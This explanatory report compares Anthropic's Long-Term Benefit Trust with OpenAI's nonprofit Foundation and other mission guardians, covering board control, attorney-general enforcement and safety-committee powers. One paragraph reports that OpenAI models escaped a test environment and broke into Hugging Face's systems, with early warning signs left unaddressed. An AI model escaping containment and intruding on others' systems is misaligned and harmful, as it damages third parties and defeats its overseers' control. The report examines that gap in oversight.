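Investors and their advocates raised the question of accountability as the listing approached. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged Morgan Stanley to postpone the share sale it was helping to run. On November 10, SOC published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious. Kahn reports a broader complaint that the Trust and the founders' special votes together leave public stockholders little say over strategy.

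Stockholders' lack of control is a drawback, but Anthropic told them about it before they bought. An investor who dislikes the arrangement can refuse to buy the stock or demand a lower price. This defense is weaker for people whose pensions are in index funds, which buy a company's shares automatically once it joins the index.

Legal scholars have asked what will make directors keep their promises to everyone else if they do not answer to investors. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued that executives rarely have good reason to sacrifice profit for the public, and that freeing them from stockholders would make them less accountable without making them more generous. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas talked with Tallarita about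 Anthropic's trustees and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

The Trust partly meets Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection to relying on directors' consciences, because Class T directors can lose their seats if they neglect the mission. But the same question arises about the trustees. They own no stock that might tempt them to put profit first, but that also means they lose no money if they do the job badly. Their reputations are at stake, which probably matters a lot to a former Federal Reserve chair, but this only gives them a reason to do the job well if others can see what they do.

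Anthropic's case is that trustees need this insulation. If they depended on stockholders, they would push directors towards profit just as stockholders already do.

This is a good argument for insulating trustees from investors, but not from everyone else. An outside body could nominate some trustees, for instance, or the Trust could publish its reasons for choosing or removing directors. Neither would give investors more power. The trustees would lose some privacy, and they might be less frank with one another if they had to publish too much. Publishing reasons after each appointment would avoid most of that problem.

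Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, closes with two pages of commentary from the Trust. That is more than Delaware law requires, but the trustees' comments appear in a document that the company publishes about itself, after its own assessment of its progress. A separate annual report from the Trust, covering its votes and its disagreements with management, would help outsiders better judge whether the trustees are doing their job.

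## How does the Trust compare with OpenAI's nonprofit control, and how have such bodies fared under pressure?

Like the trustees of Anthropic's Trust, the people who control OpenAI choose their own successors, and stockholders cannot vote them out. But OpenAI's controlling body is a charity, so two state attorneys general can hold it to its purpose. It also owns about a quarter of the company. No public official oversees Anthropic's Trust, and the Trust has no claim on the company's profits.

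### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a commercial arm that could take investors' money but capped their profits. In December 2024 it proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation without a cap. The nonprofit would have owned a large stake but lost control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed. It still planned to remove the cap.

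OpenAI announced the final structure on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial arm became OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26% of the stock, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors with the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, so it could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but it carries almost no votes.) Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The other stockholders have one small power, to remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Fried and Reiter doubt that this will matter much, because the Foundation can fill the empty seats with anyone it likes.

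The weak point is that the two boards are nearly the same. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the commercial board. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". It does avoid that, but it leaves most of the Foundation's directors supervising themselves. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on the body that appoints the directors who could dismiss him. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

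Two bank and finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, objects that the companies they run are significant OpenAI customers.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI contains most of the terms, and Delaware obtained very similar ones:

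- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' returns.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new stock that votes on directors.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its own rights.
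- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The first term is stricter than anything that binds Anthropic's directors. Their duty to balance lets them decide that a safety measure costs too much, whereas OpenAI's directors are not allowed to reason that way about safety. But OpenAI's directors decide what counts as a safety question, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its definition.

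### The committee that can halt a release

Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to add safeguards or halt the release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Trust has no comparable power.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the commercial board and receives the same information as its directors.

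Paul Christiano has had a similar position since September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and the committee and made him a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the Trust's first trustees. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, and will recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. His appointment gave the Foundation a second director who is not on the commercial board, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline.

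The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He recalled no pushback. At the time of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has, but he chairs the committee and did not say which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time.

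A less encouraging case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the break-in, the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

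The power to halt a release does little to prevent harm a model causes during testing. The committee may also oversee how OpenAI develops and tests models, but its members depend on the company to tell them about problems. They are part-time directors and, as far as outsiders can tell, have no staff of their own.

### The three arrangements compared

Patagonia's trust is a useful third case because it has full control and no outside investors to satisfy.

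| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Patagonia Purpose Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it holds | One Class T share | Class N stock and 26% of the equity at closing | All the voting stock |
| Directors it picks | Four of seven, one subject to an extra approval | All | Must approve all |
| Who picks its members | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's directors | The Chouinard family |
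| Financial interest | None | Its equity and a right to more | 2% of all stock, which it can never sell |
| Who can amend the arrangement | Trustees with stockholders; founders with employees can apparently override the Trust | For its main rights, nobody without the Foundation's consent | Changes to the company's charter need the trust's approval |
| Who can enforce it | Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | An independent Protector |
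| What is public | Certificate of incorporation and, since October 2026, the Trust Agreement | The attorneys general's terms and the company's charter, but not the contract on the committee's approval right | The company's description of the structure |

The OpenAI Foundation has much stronger formal powers than the Trust. It picks the company's whole board, can stop a release directly and can block changes to its own powers. But the Trust is more separate from the company it oversees, since no trustee is an Anthropic director or executive.

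### Who can enforce the purpose

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This mattered when OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control, because two public officials could refuse, and OpenAI changed its plan.

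The Trust is not a charity, so it depends on the company and certain stockholders, the enforcers that Morley and colleagues list. If they all agreed to let the Trust weaken, apparently no official would have standing to object on the public's behalf.

Attorneys general have their own weaknesses as supervisors. They are politicians with small staffs and many other duties, and they may want things from the company besides safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) counts OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions the state won, and a company that can threaten to leave has some leverage over its supervisor.

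The terms are not permanent either, since California and OpenAI can end their memorandum at any time by written agreement. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the study with Idan Reiter, says he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 terms if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner.

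Since Fried said this in June, Anthropic has gone public even though outside investors cannot elect its board. That makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that stock market investors will not accept such arrangements.

### A guardian with a fortune at stake

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total includes a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's original stake implied a $500 billion valuation for OpenAI, so the warrant pays off above about $5 trillion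 if the number of shares stays the same.

This wealth lets the Foundation pursue its mission in ways the Trust cannot. It can pay for medical research or work on AI's risks, and it could hire its own experts without asking OpenAI for a budget. So far it has given away little compared with what it owns. According to EconoTimes, the Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

The drawback is that safety decisions now affect the Foundation's wealth. If a long delay halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would have more than $80 billion less to give away. Its directors couldn't keep that money for themselves, but a director could sincerely argue that releasing a lucrative model serves humanity because the proceeds will pay for cures. An Anthropic trustee might argue that the company must stay rich to keep its influence, but the Trust itself gains nothing if the stock goes up.

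### OpenAI, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive and director. It had almost complete legal power to do so. The nonprofit controlled the commercial arm outright, and OpenAI had warned investors that the mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which Fried and Reiter say owned 49% of the commercial arm, found out moments before the announcement and had no right to overrule the board.

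The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think concern about safety was at least part of the motive, but Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust instead. The episode is therefore better evidence of whether a mission-driven board can dismiss a chief executive than of whether one can enforce safety.

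Executives, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and their colleagues. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first picked to replace Altman. When one executive protested that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, a director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

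On November 22 the board gave in. Altman returned, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat.

The employees forced this result without a court order or stockholder vote. They could do so because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the directors had refused, they would have kept legal control of the company but lost almost all of its employees.

The 2025 terms do not fix this weakness, because an attorney general can defend the Foundation's right to choose directors but cannot make researchers stay. Anthropic's trustees could not make them stay either if the directors they elected dismissed Dario Amodei and the staff sided with him.

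### Ben & Jerry's against its owner

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Nine of its 11 seats belonged to directors who chose their own successors and whom Unilever could not remove. These directors had primary responsibility for the mission and could block uses of the trademark that harmed the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled everything else, including the budget and the appointment of the chief executive.

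For about twenty years, Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the board wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states sold their Unilever holdings in response, and the licensee sued.

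Unilever ended the licensee's lawsuit in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

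The board's legal power was real but narrow. Unilever won because it controlled the money, the management and the business assets, and could use other means to give the licensee what the board had tried to take away.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They say the same of OpenAI in 2023, where Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. Their account of Ben & Jerry's is detailed, though Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers. The damage to investors is hard to measure because Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement but published disappointing results at about the same time.

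These are only two cases, and both ended in public fights. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a guardian gets its way privately, as the Ben & Jerry's board may have done over the factory. Kolter's two delays became public only because he had to testify. Still, the failures suggest that a guardian should know, before it acts, whether the people who run the business can bypass it.

### Has any other AI developer copied the Trust?

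Anthropic appears to be the only AI developer that has given a trust the right to elect directors. Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but it belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes as a traditional for-profit corporation.

Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors cannot remove. Sutskever and Murati both saw OpenAI's crisis from the inside, and Gioino reports that neither gave their new company such a guardian.
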